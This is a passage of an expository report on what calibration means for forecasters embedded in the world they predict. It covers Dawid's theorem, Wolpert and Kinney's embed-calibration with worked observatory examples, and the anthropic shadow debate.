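# Calibration of predictors that are part of the universe they predict

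## What calibration is, and what changes when the forecaster is part of the world

Calibration is a standard for judging probability forecasts. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a certain probability occur about that often. For example, when a calibrated forecaster gives a 30 percent chance of rain, it rains on about 30 percent of those days. Meteorologists have long checked their forecasts this way, and researchers in statistics, philosophy and machine learning apply the same standard to medical risk scores, personal opinions and the outputs of neural networks.

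The usual definition of calibration assumes that the forecaster is outside the world. A weather forecaster, for example, receives data and outputs a number that has no effect on the weather. But every actual forecaster is an embedded predictor, a physical part of the universe whose events it predicts. Making a forecast is therefore also an event, which happens in some histories of the universe and not in others. A history is one complete way the universe could go, across all time, including everything the predictor does. What calibration means for an embedded predictor depends on which assumptions of the outside view have to be dropped.

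### Two definitions

The shorter definition is that, given a forecast of p, the event has probability p, or P(event | forecast = p) = p. *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (Derr, Finocchiaro and Williamson, 2025) states this for a predictor f that reads an input X and forecasts an outcome Y, where Y is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. The predictor is calibrated if the expected value of Y, given f(X) = p, equals p for every p that f outputs. The paper calls this the "vanilla" definition to distinguish it from the dozens of variants.

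The other definition uses long-run frequency and needs only a record of forecasts and outcomes, not a probability distribution. The statistician A. P. Dawid described it in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982). From a very long sequence of rain forecasts, we select the days when the forecast probability was close to some value and find the share of those days on which it rained. We repeat this for every value and plot the shares against the forecasts. The forecaster is well calibrated if the curve is the diagonal.

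When the cases are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the law of large numbers makes the two definitions converge, but otherwise they can differ. Dawid liked the frequency version because it avoids the question of the "true" probability of rain on a particular Tuesday, a notion he doubted had much practical meaning. But it needs many cases, and some questions come up only once. The conditional version can handle a single case, but only after someone has specified what the distribution is over. That is a technicality for an outside predictor but most of the problem for an embedded one, because the natural candidate is a distribution over histories, and the predictor exists in only some of them.

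Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, also defines calibration without infinite sequences. He calls predictions for a finite set of events calibrated if they add up to the number of those events that occur. A hundred forecasts of 0.6 add up to 60, so they are calibrated if exactly 60 of the events occur, no matter which 60.

### A hundred days of rain forecasts

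Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of rain each day for 100 days. She says 10 percent on 50 days, and it rains on 5 of them. She says 30 percent on another 30 days, and it rains on 9. She says 80 percent on the remaining 20 days, and it rains on 16. In each group, the fraction of rainy days equals the probability she gave, so she is perfectly calibrated on this record. It rained on 30 of the 100 days.

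Her neighbour says 30 percent every morning without looking at the sky. All 100 days fall into a single group, and 30 of them are wet, so he is perfectly calibrated too.

He is also no help to anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The average squared gap between forecast and outcome, a common measure of accuracy, is 0.14 for her and 0.21 for him, entirely because she separates the days when rain is likely from the days when it is unlikely. Dawid cites the forecaster who always states the base rate as the reason calibration is not sufficient for good forecasting. *Safe Probability* (Grünwald, 2016) gives the example of a forecaster in the Netherlands who says 50 percent every day of the year, which is roughly calibrated there but not very useful. Grünwald adds that the best possible forecasts are calibrated under any scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities, but that a calibrated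 forecaster can still do far worse than the best.

So calibration is a minimal standard. That makes it a good test for embedded predictors, because a predictor that cannot meet it is unlikely to meet a stronger one.

### Calibrated by one's own lights

A Bayesian forecaster starts from one probability distribution, Π, over everything that might happen. Each day's forecast is the probability of rain under Π, given all he has learned so far, including how yesterday's forecast turned out. Dawid proved that such a forecaster must expect to be calibrated, even under a much stricter test than the usual one.

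Suppose an examiner picks a test set of days. He may use any rule, provided he decides whether to include each day before its outcome is known, using only what the forecaster already knows. Let r(k) be the share of wet days among those he has picked up to day k, and q(k) the average forecast on those days. The theorem is that, with Π-probability one, r(k) − q(k) goes to zero if he picks infinitely many days. Ordinary calibration is a special case. If he picks the days on which the forecast was very near 30 percent, q(k) stays near 30 percent, so r(k) must end up near 30 percent too. The examiner must choose before seeing the outcomes because otherwise he could pick only dry days, and r(k) would be zero whatever the forecasts had been.

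The proof uses each test day's error, which is the outcome (1 or 0) minus the forecast. Under Π, the error has expected value zero given what the forecaster knew at the time. If we divide the error on the nth test day by n and add up the results, the running total is a martingale, a process whose next step always has expected value zero given its past. Its variance never exceeds a quarter of 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which is π²/24, or about 0.41. A martingale with bounded variance converges, and Kronecker's lemma, a standard result, then implies that the plain average of the errors goes to zero.

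The theorem holds "with Π-probability one", and Π is the forecaster's own distribution, so it shows that the forecaster is certain he will be calibrated. It doesn't guarantee that he will be calibrated on the actual weather. The statistician Joseph Kadane, in a comment printed with Dawid's article, describes a person who is sure it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. These beliefs are coherent, meaning they obey the laws of probability, so the theorem applies to him. Kadane expected that such a person would soon see an event he had thought impossible.

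Dawid doubted that a cleverer distribution could be calibrated whatever happens, but he did not rule it out. Oakes (1985) pointed out that, for any one forecaster's distribution, one can construct a law for the weather under which he is not calibrated, by making the chance of rain each day a function of his forecast that never equals the forecast.

Dawid took the theorem as bad news for the Bayesian account of rationality. Suppose that each day a forecaster names a temperature that he thinks tomorrow's maximum has a 50 percent chance of exceeding, and for years the maximum exceeds it 80 percent of the time. He can't coherently correct this by guessing higher, because he already knew about the earlier misses when he made each forecast and still judged the probability to be 50 percent. Changing that probability would mean giving the same event two probabilities on the same information. A coherent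 forecaster therefore has to attribute the misses to luck, however long they continue. Dawid concluded that a sensible person treats his own distribution as tentatively as statistical software, and patches or discards it when it stops working. He admitted that this is incoherent by Bayesian standards. Kadane was less troubled. He replied, correctly, that no finite run of misses contradicts a claim about the infinite limit and that Π already contains the forecaster's planned response to any such run, but neither point makes the forecasts more accurate.

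This inward guarantee is closely related to the reflection principle, which Bas van Fraassen proposed as a rule for opinions about one's own future opinions. In its numerical form, which *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle* calls forward-looking, today's probability for A, on the supposition that tomorrow's probability for A will be x, should itself be x. This is the conditional definition of calibration with today's opinion in place of the world's probabilities, a link that Derr and colleagues also draw. In *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, van Fraassen (1995) defends a looser version with the example of a weatherman who announces a 50 percent chance of rain on the evening news although, by his own manual, any data that could arrive overnight will bring the morning forecast below 20 percent. Something is clearly wrong with his forecast before anyone knows whether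 it will rain. The principle has well-known counterexamples, as Briggs notes in *Distorted Reflection*. Ulysses, for example, expected the sirens to derange him, so he had good reason not to defer to his later self. Even where the principle holds, it only constrains how a person's opinions relate to each other.

An extra assumption ties them to the world. Dawid considers a forecaster who spreads his belief over a family of possible laws for the weather, giving every part of the family some weight. If the true law belongs to the family and data can single it out, his forecasts approach the true probabilities, and he is calibrated with probability one under the true law, not just under his own.

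It is easy to miss that the assumption has failed. Suppose the forecaster treats each day as an independent toss of the same biased coin, with no initial preference for any bias. After r wet days out of n, he forecasts rain with probability (r + 1)/(n + 2). Suppose also that it actually rains on 65 percent of days after a wet day and 15 percent of days after a dry one, or 30 percent of days overall. His forecast settles at 30 percent, so he is calibrated in the plain sense. But an examiner who checks only the days after rain will find that he forecast 30 percent and it rained on 65 percent of them.

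### Alexei and Emmy

Realizability is the assumption that the true process is among the hypotheses a predictor considers. It looks harmless for a forecaster that can be arbitrarily large. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses two characters to explain why it looks different for a forecaster that is part of the world it predicts.

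Demski and Garrabrant call an agent embedded if it is part of the world it reasons about, and dualistic if it is outside that world. Alexei, who is playing a video game, is dualistic. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can hold in his mind every game it might turn out to be, and he never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy is embedded. She is smaller than the world that contains her, so she cannot store even one exact model of it. She is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her, there may be copies of her elsewhere, and no clear boundary separates her observations and actions from the rest of the world. Demski and Garrabrant are mainly interested in how such agents choose, but most of the difficulties begin with what Emmy can believe, before she makes any choice.

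Dawid's Bayesian is like Alexei. His distribution covers every event that could ever bear on a forecast, including his own earlier forecasts, and he never forgets anything. Kadane objected in 1982 that people cannot even list all those events. He meant this as a practical objection, but for Emmy the problem is one of principle, because a complete list would have to include a complete description of Emmy herself.

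An outside forecaster, then, enjoys four assumptions that the definition of calibration never mentions:

- It is sure to exist and to get the question.
- There is exactly one of it.
- Its forecast does not affect the outcome.
- The truth is among its hypotheses.

Each of the cases in this report takes away at least one of them.

### Losing the four assumptions

Even without realizability, a Bayesian predicts nearly as well as the best hypothesis on his list. If he gives a hypothesis a starting weight of w, the probability he assigns to any sequence of data is at least w times the probability that hypothesis assigns. His total loss, measured by the logarithm of the probabilities, therefore never exceeds the hypothesis's loss by more than log(1/w). But Demski and Garrabrant warn that anything beyond this can fail, so his beliefs may swing back and forth forever and his probabilities "may not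 be calibrated".

A small example shows both faults. A forecaster considers two hypotheses, that it rains independently on 80 percent of days or on 20 percent, and gives them equal weight at the start. In fact each day's weather is a fair coin toss. Each wet day multiplies the odds in favour of the wet hypothesis by four and each dry day divides them by four, so the odds depend only on the lead of wet days over dry ones. That lead follows a random walk and never stops changing sign. When wet days lead by three, the odds are 64 to 1 and the forecast is 79 percent; when they trail by three, it is 21 percent. In the long run the gap is nearly always larger than three, so the forecast is nearly always close to 80 or 20 percent, yet it rains half the time in either case. The forecaster's total log loss always stays within log 2 of the better hypothesis's, but even that hypothesis predicts badly.

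An embedded predictor is exposed to this because the world contains the predictor, so an exact hypothesis about the world would have to include all of the predictor's own calculations. Two of the later cases begin with this problem. Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that weighs every computable hypothesis, is not itself computable, so it is not among the hypotheses it weighs. Logical induction assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, but no computable set of probabilities agrees with all the consequences of a rich enough theory, so the predictor never has a single fully correct hypothesis to converge on.

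A separate assumption is that the forecast does not affect the outcome, and losing it can be worse. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone mapping a road that is still under construction, where the builders will see the map and build the road to make it wrong. As they put it, "different maps create different worlds". Realizability can then be inconsistent, not just doubtful, because adopting the true hypothesis would make it false. The extreme case is the machine that does the opposite of what anyone predicts, which makes every definite forecast wrong. The assumption also fails in a milder way for published forecasts of elections or prices, since people react to the forecast but aren't set on proving it wrong. Logical induction has the same problem when a statement is about the predictor's own probabilities.

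The hundred-day record had one forecaster making one forecast per day, so counting days and counting forecasts gave the same answer. But a world that contains a predictor may also contain copies of it, all with the same evidence and all giving the same forecast. If there are more copies when the event happens than when it doesn't, the event happens for a larger share of forecasts than of days, and we have to choose which share to use for calibration. The case where the number of forecasters depends on the world is about this choice.

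Finally, an embedded predictor's existence can depend on the outcome it predicts. Dawid's theorem holds only if the examiner chooses his days without looking at the outcomes, and that condition can fail when the outcome affects whether there is a forecast to check. For example, a computer with no battery might run on the local power grid and be asked whether the grid is up at this moment. If the grid is down one night in ten, the right figure over all nights is 90 percent, but the grid is up on every night when the computer answers.

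The forecasting condition is that the predictor exists, receives the question and answers it. A predictor outside the world can ignore this condition because it always holds. For a predictor inside the world, it holds in some histories and fails in others, and the definition of calibration, P(event | forecast = p) = p, covers only the histories in which it holds. The physicist David Wolpert and a colleague have written a definition of calibration that makes this condition explicit, for a scientist who is part of the universe she studies.

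## Wolpert and Kinney's definition of calibration for a scientist inside the universe

Wolpert and the philosopher David Kinney define calibration twice in *A Stochastic Model of Mathematics and Science* (2022), once for a mathematician who predicts the answers to mathematical questions and once for a scientist who predicts the outcomes of experiments. The two definitions are almost the same, except that the second counts only the histories in which the scientist makes her forecast, because she is a physical part of what she predicts.

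### Stochastic mathematical systems

Both definitions use a stochastic mathematical system, which is a random process that produces questions paired with answers. Wolpert and Kinney call each pair a claim, and they put no limits on what can be a question or an answer. A question might be whether a formula is a theorem, what 485 + 923874 equals, or whether a certain tritium atom will decay by a certain time.

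At each step, the process outputs a finite list of claims. A working mathematician, for example, carries over the claims she already accepts, thinks of some new questions, and perhaps answers them. Chance affects which questions she takes up and how she answers them.

Let P(q, C) be the probability that the output at some step includes an answer to question q together with all the claims in a set C, possibly among others. Let P((q, v), C) be the probability that it includes C and the particular answer v. The response distribution is the ratio of the two:

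P(v | q, C) = P((q, v), C) / P(q, C)

This is the chance that the system answers v, given that it answers q at all and accepts C. Wolpert and Kinney interpret a person's response distribution as her beliefs. The distribution puts all the probability on one answer for 2 + 2, and spreads it over many answers for a difficult integral that she has to estimate by hand.

The framework also allows mathematics to be random. Wolpert and Kinney had already asked what would follow if it were, in *Noisy Deductive Reasoning* (2020). The Santa Fe Institute, where Wolpert is a professor, gives the example that even the answer to "what is 2+2?" might be drawn from a distribution. Few mathematicians would accept this, but the definitions of calibration do not depend on it, because an ordinary mathematical fact can be treated as a distribution with all its probability on one answer.

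### A mathematician and an oracle

To judge the mathematician's predictions, Wolpert and Kinney compare them with an oracle, a second system whose answers count as correct. Following the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, they suggest using the community of all mathematicians in the infinitely long run as the oracle. They assume that, from some point on, this community never drops a claim it has accepted. From then on, the chance that its output includes a given set of claims never falls. Since that chance can't exceed 1, it approaches a limit, which is the oracle's probability for that set.

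Suppose x is the question whether P = NP, a famous open problem in computer science. The mathematician's own question, q, is what distribution the oracle has over the answers to x. Her answer v specifies a distribution, which we can write as r(v), and C is a set of claims she already accepts. In slightly simplified notation, she is calibrated with tolerance ε if

Σ P₂(v | q, C) · D[ r(v), P₁( · | x, C) ] ≤ ε,

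where the sum is over her possible answers v, P₂ is her response distribution and P₁ is the oracle's. D measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero only when they are identical. The standard choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between them. So we take each answer she might give, measure its distance from the oracle's distribution, and average these distances according to how likely she is to give each answer.

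The definition measures the error in each estimate and then averages those errors. Wolpert and Kinney describe a science journalist who estimates the chance that a randomly chosen mathematician believes P = NP. He is equally likely to answer 95 percent or 50 percent. Suppose the correct figure is 72.5 percent. His estimates average to the correct figure, but each one is off by 22.5 percentage points, so the definition doesn't count him as calibrated.

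On the oracle's side, the definition conditions on x and C. It includes C because the mathematician relies on the mathematics of her day, and Wolpert and Kinney want to know how good her predictions are if the future community agrees with that mathematics. It leaves out her question q and answer v because Wolpert and Kinney treat the mathematician and the oracle as independent, so her having made a prediction gives no information about the oracle's answers.

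A system can also be its own oracle. Wolpert and Kinney call a system honest if, after stating a distribution for the answers to x, it answers x according to that distribution. Honesty in this sense is close to the reflection principle, and it does condition on the stated answer v. A mathematician can be calibrated without being honest, for example if she correctly predicts that the community will accept P ≠ NP but believes the opposite herself.

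### The universe as the second system

For a scientist, the second system is the physical universe. Its questions specify experiments and its answers are their outcomes. If the question is whether a tritium atom decays by a certain time, the answer is what the atom does. A complete set of the universe's claims corresponds to a history. Wolpert and Kinney take the "block universe" view, in which past, present and future all belong to one structure, and they don't assume that the universe produces its claims in chronological order.

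The scientist is part of that structure too. Her memories, the question she is considering and the answer she gives are all physical states of her brain, so the universe's claims describe them. Wolpert and Kinney represent this with a function E, which takes a set of the universe's claims and returns the scientist's claims. E discards nearly all the detail in the universe's claims. For example, the number of stars in the Andromeda galaxy could be different without changing her thoughts, so many histories lead to the same state of mind. The inverse, E⁻¹, takes a state of mind S and returns all the histories that lead to it. The universe embeds the scientist if P₂(S) = P₁(E⁻¹[S]), which means the probability of each state of mind is the total probability of the histories that lead to it.

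The second definition, which Wolpert and Kinney call embed-calibration, is

Σ P₂(v | q, C) · D[ r(v), P₁( · | x, E⁻¹[{(q, v)} ∪ C]) ] ≤ ε.

The only change is the last term. The outcome's probability now covers just the histories in which all of the following hold:

- The experimental question x has an answer.
- The scientist has the memories C.
- She considers the question q.
- She answers v.

The mathematician's definition has counterparts only for the first two. Wolpert and Kinney add the others because making a prediction is a physical event, so it limits what state the universe can be in. This limit is the forecasting condition. They allow C to be empty. If it is, and ε is zero, embed-calibration becomes the familiar P(event | forecast = p) = p, except that the histories the probability covers are now explicit.

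C also changes meaning, from a set of claims that both the mathematician and the oracle accept to a pattern in the scientist's brain. If she remembers reading in a textbook about radioactive decay, the relevant histories are all those in which she has that memory, including any in which the book was wrong or she only dreamed of reading it. A calibrated forecast therefore has to allow for the chance that her memories are false.

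When C is not empty, embed-calibration is stricter than ordinary calibration. The neighbour who says 30 percent every morning is embed-calibrated as long as he hasn't looked at the sky. But if he has seen black clouds and C includes that memory, only histories with black clouds count, and 30 percent is too low.

### Clear and stormy histories

Suppose the weather is clear in half of all histories and stormy in the other half. A scientist at a mountain observatory runs an experiment to look for a signal, and forecasts whether it will appear. Storms tend to keep her at home, so she runs the experiment and makes a forecast in 80 percent of the clear histories but only 20 percent of the stormy ones. The signal appears in 80 percent of clear histories and 20 percent of stormy ones, whether or not anyone forecasts it. She works in a windowless room and doesn't remember the weather.

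The numbers for 100 typical histories are:

| Weather | Histories | With a signal | With a forecast | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 50 | 40 | 40 | 32 |
| Stormy | 50 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| All | 100 | 50 | 50 | 34 |

The signal appears in 50 of the 100 histories, so its overall probability is 0.50. But the scientist makes a forecast in only 50 histories, and the signal appears in 34 of those. If she is calibrated, her forecast is 34/50, or 0.68.

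Her forecasts and the signal are both more common in clear weather, so the fact that she is forecasting is evidence that the weather is clear. Her forecast does not cause the signal. It raises the probability of clear weather from 0.5 to 0.8, which makes the probability of the signal 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. In the 50 histories without a forecast, the signal appears only 16 times, or 32 percent, so its overall frequency is 0.50.

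The experimental question here is whether the signal appears, which has an answer in every history. If the question were what her experiment detects, it would have an answer only in histories where she runs the experiment, so conditioning on the question alone would give 0.68.

The forecasting condition multiplies the odds of an event by the chance of a forecast if the event happens, divided by the chance of a forecast if it doesn't. The scientist makes a forecast in 34 of the 50 histories with a signal and in 16 of the 50 without, so even odds become 34 to 16. If the two chances are equal, as they are for a forecaster who works every day, the condition doesn't change the odds. The computer that runs on the power grid never makes a forecast when the event doesn't happen, so its only calibrated answer is 100 percent.

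What the scientist remembers can make the condition redundant. If she sees a clear sky on her way in, the right answer is 0.80 whether we count all clear histories or only those in which she makes a forecast, because once the weather is known, her forecasting gives no further information about the signal.

The signal's probability is 0.50 across all 100 histories and 0.68 across those in which the scientist makes a forecast. Both numbers are correct, so 0.68 isn't a distortion, even though it depends on her habits. In the histories where she makes a forecast, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome is 0.25 if she says 0.50 and about 0.22 if she says 0.68. Across all 100 histories, 0.50 would still score 0.25, but 0.68 would score 0.28. Someone deciding whether to build an automatic detector that runs in all weathers should use 0.50. The scientist should use 0.68 when she forecasts,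 and so should anyone who reads her forecast and knows nothing else about the weather. If someone asks her how often the signal appears across all histories, she can consistently answer 0.50, because that is a different question.

### The answer itself as evidence

So far, only the fact that she answers has been informative, not which answer she gives. But the definition conditions on v, so a scientist's answers can be calibrated for reasons she doesn't know.

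Suppose that low air pressure gives her a headache, and headaches make her pessimistic. In the 50 histories with a forecast, she says 0.74 in 36 clear ones and 4 stormy ones, and 0.44 in the other 4 clear ones and 6 stormy ones. When she says 0.74, the weather is clear 90 percent of the time, so the signal appears with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. When she says 0.44, the weather is clear 40 percent of the time, and the same calculation gives 0.44. She is perfectly embed-calibrated, even though she thinks her moods have nothing to do with the signal.

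Another scientist tosses a coin to choose between 0.60 and 0.76. Her answers also average 0.68, but the coin has no connection with the weather. The signal appears 68 percent of the time whichever number she gives, so both numbers are wrong.

The definition therefore doesn't always pick out one forecast. Always saying 0.68 is calibrated, and so is the pattern of 0.74 and 0.44. If announcing the forecast also affects the outcome, several answers may each be correct once announced, as *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) points out, and embed-calibration gives no reason to prefer one of them. When ε is above zero, the definition can also allow large errors in rare answers, because an answer she gives once in a thousand times adds only a thousandth of its divergence to the total.

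### More lines of evidence

Wolpert and Kinney use their definitions to justify two habits of reasoning. One is to believe a claim more strongly when several lines of evidence support it, as mathematicians do when they find a second proof. Philosophers call this the variety of evidence thesis, and Wolpert and Kinney quote the philosopher Jürgen Landes's 2020 conclusion that Bayesian attempts to justify it in full generality had failed.

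Wolpert and Kinney begin with background claims β and further sets of claims, B(1) to B(N). These sets count as lines of evidence for an answer v* if each one raises the probability of v* when we add it alone to β, and if the probability also rises at every step when we add them one after another. The second requirement excludes sets of claims that support v* separately but undermine each other. In an appendix, they derive this requirement from another condition, roughly that the lines of evidence are correlated at least as strongly when v* is the answer as they are in general.

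The probabilities here are the mathematician's average prediction of the oracle, over all the answers she might give. The theorem has three main conditions:

- The B's are lines of evidence for v* under her average prediction.
- She is calibrated for every combination of them.
- The tolerance ε is small enough.

Given these conditions, and a technical requirement that D varies smoothly, each new line of evidence also raises the oracle's probability of v*.

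The proof relies on D being convex, which means that the divergence of an average is never more than the average of the divergences. Her average prediction must therefore be within ε of the oracle's distribution at every stage. If ε is small compared with the rise in her prediction, the oracle's probability must rise too. Suppose a second proof raises her average prediction from 0.60 to 0.70. If the oracle's probability is always less than 0.05 from hers, it is below 0.65 before the second proof and above 0.65 after it. For the Kullback–Leibler divergence, any ε below 0.005 guarantees that the two probabilities are this close.

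The theorem assumes that more lines of evidence raise the mathematician's own prediction, and it shows that the oracle's probability then rises as well. This excludes consistent delusion, because someone whose mistakes all support each other could have many lines of evidence for 1 + 1 = 3 but would not be calibrated. However, the theorem does not compare varied evidence with an equal amount of similar evidence, as the variety of evidence thesis usually does.

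For a scientist, the result holds only on average. She gives each possible answer in a different set of histories, so the universe's probability of v* is different for each answer. More lines of evidence raise the average of these probabilities, weighted by how likely she is to give each answer.

A scientist would probably care more about the reverse result, that if the evidence makes an outcome more likely, a calibrated scientist will raise her forecast. Wolpert and Kinney prove this too, under the extra condition that the probability of v*, given that she remembers the evidence and states her answer, is proportional to its probability given the evidence alone. They take this condition to mean that her observing and forecasting have no meaningful effect on the probability of v*.

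That is a strong condition, and it can fail at the observatory. Suppose a backup timer causes some of the runs already counted by calling the scientist in, and also turns on a light on her control panel. The timer goes off in 15 percent of clear histories and 10 percent of stormy ones, and she always runs the experiment and makes a forecast when it does. Over all histories, the light is weak evidence for the signal. The weather is clear in 60 percent of the histories with the light on, so the signal's probability is 0.56 there, compared with 0.50 overall. But her calibrated forecast is 0.68 before she looks at the panel, and it falls to 0.56 if she sees that the light is on.

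The light is another reason for her to be at work, so her presence no longer suggests that the weather is clear. The same observation is evidence for the signal over all histories but evidence against it for the scientist.

### Abduction

The other habit is abduction, or inference from how well a claim explains something to how probable the claim is. Suppose that if some hypothesis h is true, an observation e is α times as likely as it was before, where α is more than 1. Then making the observation also makes the hypothesis α times as likely, because

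P(e | h) / P(e) = P(e, h) / (P(e) P(h)) = P(h | e) / P(h).

For example, if a hypothesis with probability 0.2 raises the probability of an observation from 0.3 to 0.9, then α is 3, and the observation raises the hypothesis's probability to 0.6. In the observatory example, clear weather raises the probability that the scientist will make a forecast from 50 to 80 percent, a factor of 1.6, so her making a forecast raises the probability of clear weather by the same factor.

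The formula applies to anyone with coherent probabilities, including someone with delusions, so Wolpert and Kinney again use calibration to connect it with the oracle. They assume that the pattern holds in the mathematician's average prediction whatever other claims she accepts. They also assume that she is calibrated, within a small enough tolerance, for each of the two questions and for the pair, and that adding the second question doesn't change the probability of an answer to the first, either in her predictions or for the oracle. Under these assumptions, the observation also raises the oracle's probability of the hypothesis.

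For a scientist, the conclusion is again an average over her possible answers, but the assumption about adding a question is harder to satisfy. It requires the probability of the first outcome to be the same whether she forecasts one experiment or both. If a laboratory asks for two forecasts only when its equipment is working well, for example, then being asked for both is evidence about the first result.

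Wolpert and Kinney also give a version in which the pattern holds in the universe and a calibrated scientist's predictions follow it. The formal statement in their preprint assumes that the pattern holds for the scientist's predictions, which would make the conclusion true by probability theory alone. But their proof and explanation both start by assuming that the pattern holds in the universe.

Wolpert and Kinney justify something weaker than "inference to the best explanation", another name for abduction. A claim becomes more probable when we observe something it explains, but may still be very improbable. If a hypothesis starts with a probability of 0.001 and makes an observation three times as likely, its probability rises only to 0.003, even if no other hypothesis explains the observation better.

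### Can the scientist work out the number?

Wolpert and Kinney offer embed-calibration as a standard for judging a scientist, not as a method she could follow. To apply it directly, she would need P₁, a distribution over everything that could happen in the universe, and E, the function that locates her own thoughts in it. She would have to know the total probability of the histories in which someone with her memories considers the same question and gives the same answer. Like Emmy, she is far too small to store such a model.

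In the observatory example, she needs to know only how common each type of weather is, how often the signal appears in each, and how often she makes a forecast in each. But she may know little about the times she stayed at home.

But she may not need it. Suppose she works at the observatory for years, and each day's weather is an independent draw with the same probabilities. She keeps a record of the days when she makes a forecast, and the signal appears on about 68 percent of them. If she forecasts that share, she will settle on 0.68 without thinking about the forecasting condition, because her record contains only days when the condition held. To get 0.50, she would need a detector that also runs on the days she stays at home.

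This works only while her reasons for forecasting stay the same. If the county improves the mountain road and she starts working in all weather, the calibrated forecast falls from 0.68 to 0.50. Her old record is then misleading, although neither the weather nor the signal has changed. If a question comes up only once, she has no record and must rely on a model.

She also has to be able to see the results. Wolpert and Kinney call a case discriminating if different outcomes would leave the scientist in different states of mind. The states don't have to resemble the outcomes, just as people can see even though the image on the retina is upside down. But someone who can't see ultraviolet light can't check a forecast about an ultraviolet pattern on a flower. Wolpert and Kinney prove that if a case is discriminating and the scientist is perfectly embed-calibrated, the distribution she states is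 also the distribution of her own later states of mind.

This gives her something to check from the inside, but she still has to know which state of mind corresponds to which outcome. Wolpert and Kinney note that a scientist who misperceives her results could make accurate predictions and wrongly conclude that they were inaccurate.

Wolpert had proved in earlier work that two reasoners in the same universe can't both be perfect predictors. He and Kinney leave open whether their own framework has a counterpart to this theorem. A counterpart would need a condition beyond calibration, because two scientists can both be perfectly calibrated if they share the windowless room, always make their forecasts together and both say 0.68.

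### Is the long-run community a fair oracle?

Wolpert and Kinney compare the scientist's predictions with what happens, but they compare the mathematician's with what a group of people eventually accepts. If the group settled forever on a false theorem, a mathematician who predicted this would be calibrated, and one who saw the mistake might not be. Wolpert and Kinney accept this consequence and avoid the word "true" in their definitions. Their theorems don't depend on using the group as the oracle, so someone who believes that mathematical truth is independent of mathematicians can use an oracle that always gives the true answer.

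But that oracle makes another problem worse. When mathematicians give P ≠ NP a probability of 90 percent, most of them expect the future community to settle on one answer, but aren't sure which. If it is certain to settle on one, the oracle's distribution puts all its probability there, and 90 percent is not a calibrated answer at ε = 0. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the penalty is infinite for giving any probability to an answer the oracle never gives. Ordinary calibration is more lenient because it would group a scientist's 90 percent forecasts about many conjectures and check whether nine in ten were right.

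The scientist doesn't have this problem, as long as histories with different outcomes can lead to the same state of mind. In each history at the observatory, the signal either appears or doesn't, yet 0.68 is a perfectly calibrated answer. The mathematician's definition has nothing similar, because it doesn't average over different ways mathematics might turn out.

Conditioning on C also causes a problem, because the mathematician's definition then considers only futures in which the community accepts everything in C. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and Percy Heawood published the error in it eleven years later. A mathematician in 1885 might have counted Kempe's proof among the settled facts. If the community is certain to reject the proof eventually, the oracle's probability given C is undefined, so we can't judge her predictions. If there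 is a small chance that the community never finds the error, we have to judge her by the futures in which it doesn't. The scientist's definition avoids this problem because it requires only that she has the memory, whether or not the memory is true. Wolpert and Kinney mention an alternative that doesn't condition on C, but they don't develop it, and neither does the version of *A Stochastic Model of Mathematics and Science* published in *Foundations of Physics*.

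Finally, a mathematician belongs to the community she makes predictions about. Wolpert and Kinney describe the oracle as the process by which all mathematicians, past and future, ask and answer questions, so it includes her own work. If she announces that a conjecture is probably false, her colleagues may stop trying to prove it and look for counterexamples, and the community may reach an answer it would otherwise have missed. Her prediction is then an event inside the system it is about, just like the scientist's. By Wolpert and Kinney's own reasoning, she therefore needs the scientist's definition of calibration, which conditions on the prediction.

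## Forecasters whose number depends on the world

The scientist at the observatory makes a forecast in some histories and not in others, but no history contains two of her, so counting histories gave the same answer as counting forecasts. If a history can contain several forecasters with the same evidence, the two counts can differ, and we have to decide which one calibration refers to.

Both situations involve observation selection, which happens when the conditions that let someone make an observation also affect what she is likely to observe. The simpler situation, in which there is either one forecaster or none, is central to a dispute about how to estimate the risk of human extinction.

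### Survivors and the anthropic shadow

Researchers estimate the risk of asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions partly from how often they have happened before. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, warned that this record is biased, because a catastrophe that killed everyone would have left nobody to study it. In their simplest model, a catastrophe happens during some past period with probability P, and humans survive it with probability Q. If there is no catastrophe, humans are certain to be here today. By Bayes's theorem, the probability that the catastrophe happened, given that humans exist now, is

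PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1, this is 0.05/0.55, or about 9 percent. Of 1,000 planets like this, 500 have a catastrophe, and the inhabitants survive on 50 of them. The other 500 planets are unharmed, so 550 planets still have inhabitants, and 50 of those have a catastrophe in their past.

Suppose we ask a survivor how likely it is that the catastrophe happened, before she has looked at the geological record. Her calibrated answer is 1/11, because the forecasting condition excludes the 450 planets where nobody survives to answer. The dispute is about what she should conclude about P, and so about the future, after she has seen the record.

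Ćirković and colleagues divide 0.5 by 1/11 to get an "overconfidence parameter" of 5.5 and conclude that the real probability is 5.5 times the initial estimate. The factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero. They write that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events that would certainly kill everyone. They use the term "anthropic shadow" for the range of catastrophes that are too severe and too recent for us to find in our own past.

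One argument that Ćirković and colleagues criticize comes from the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees, who held that particle colliders are safe because cosmic rays have struck the Earth and the Moon at higher energies for about 4.5 billion years without destroying them. Ćirković and colleagues think the Earth's survival should not reassure us, because if cosmic rays had destroyed the Earth, nobody would be here to discuss it.

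The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that there is no such bias. The figure of 5.5 describes the frequency survivors will find when P is already known, whereas a survivor knows the frequency and wants to estimate P. Thomas extends the model to many periods, each with the same chance P of an eruption, and imagines a survivor called Jack who counts the eruptions so far.

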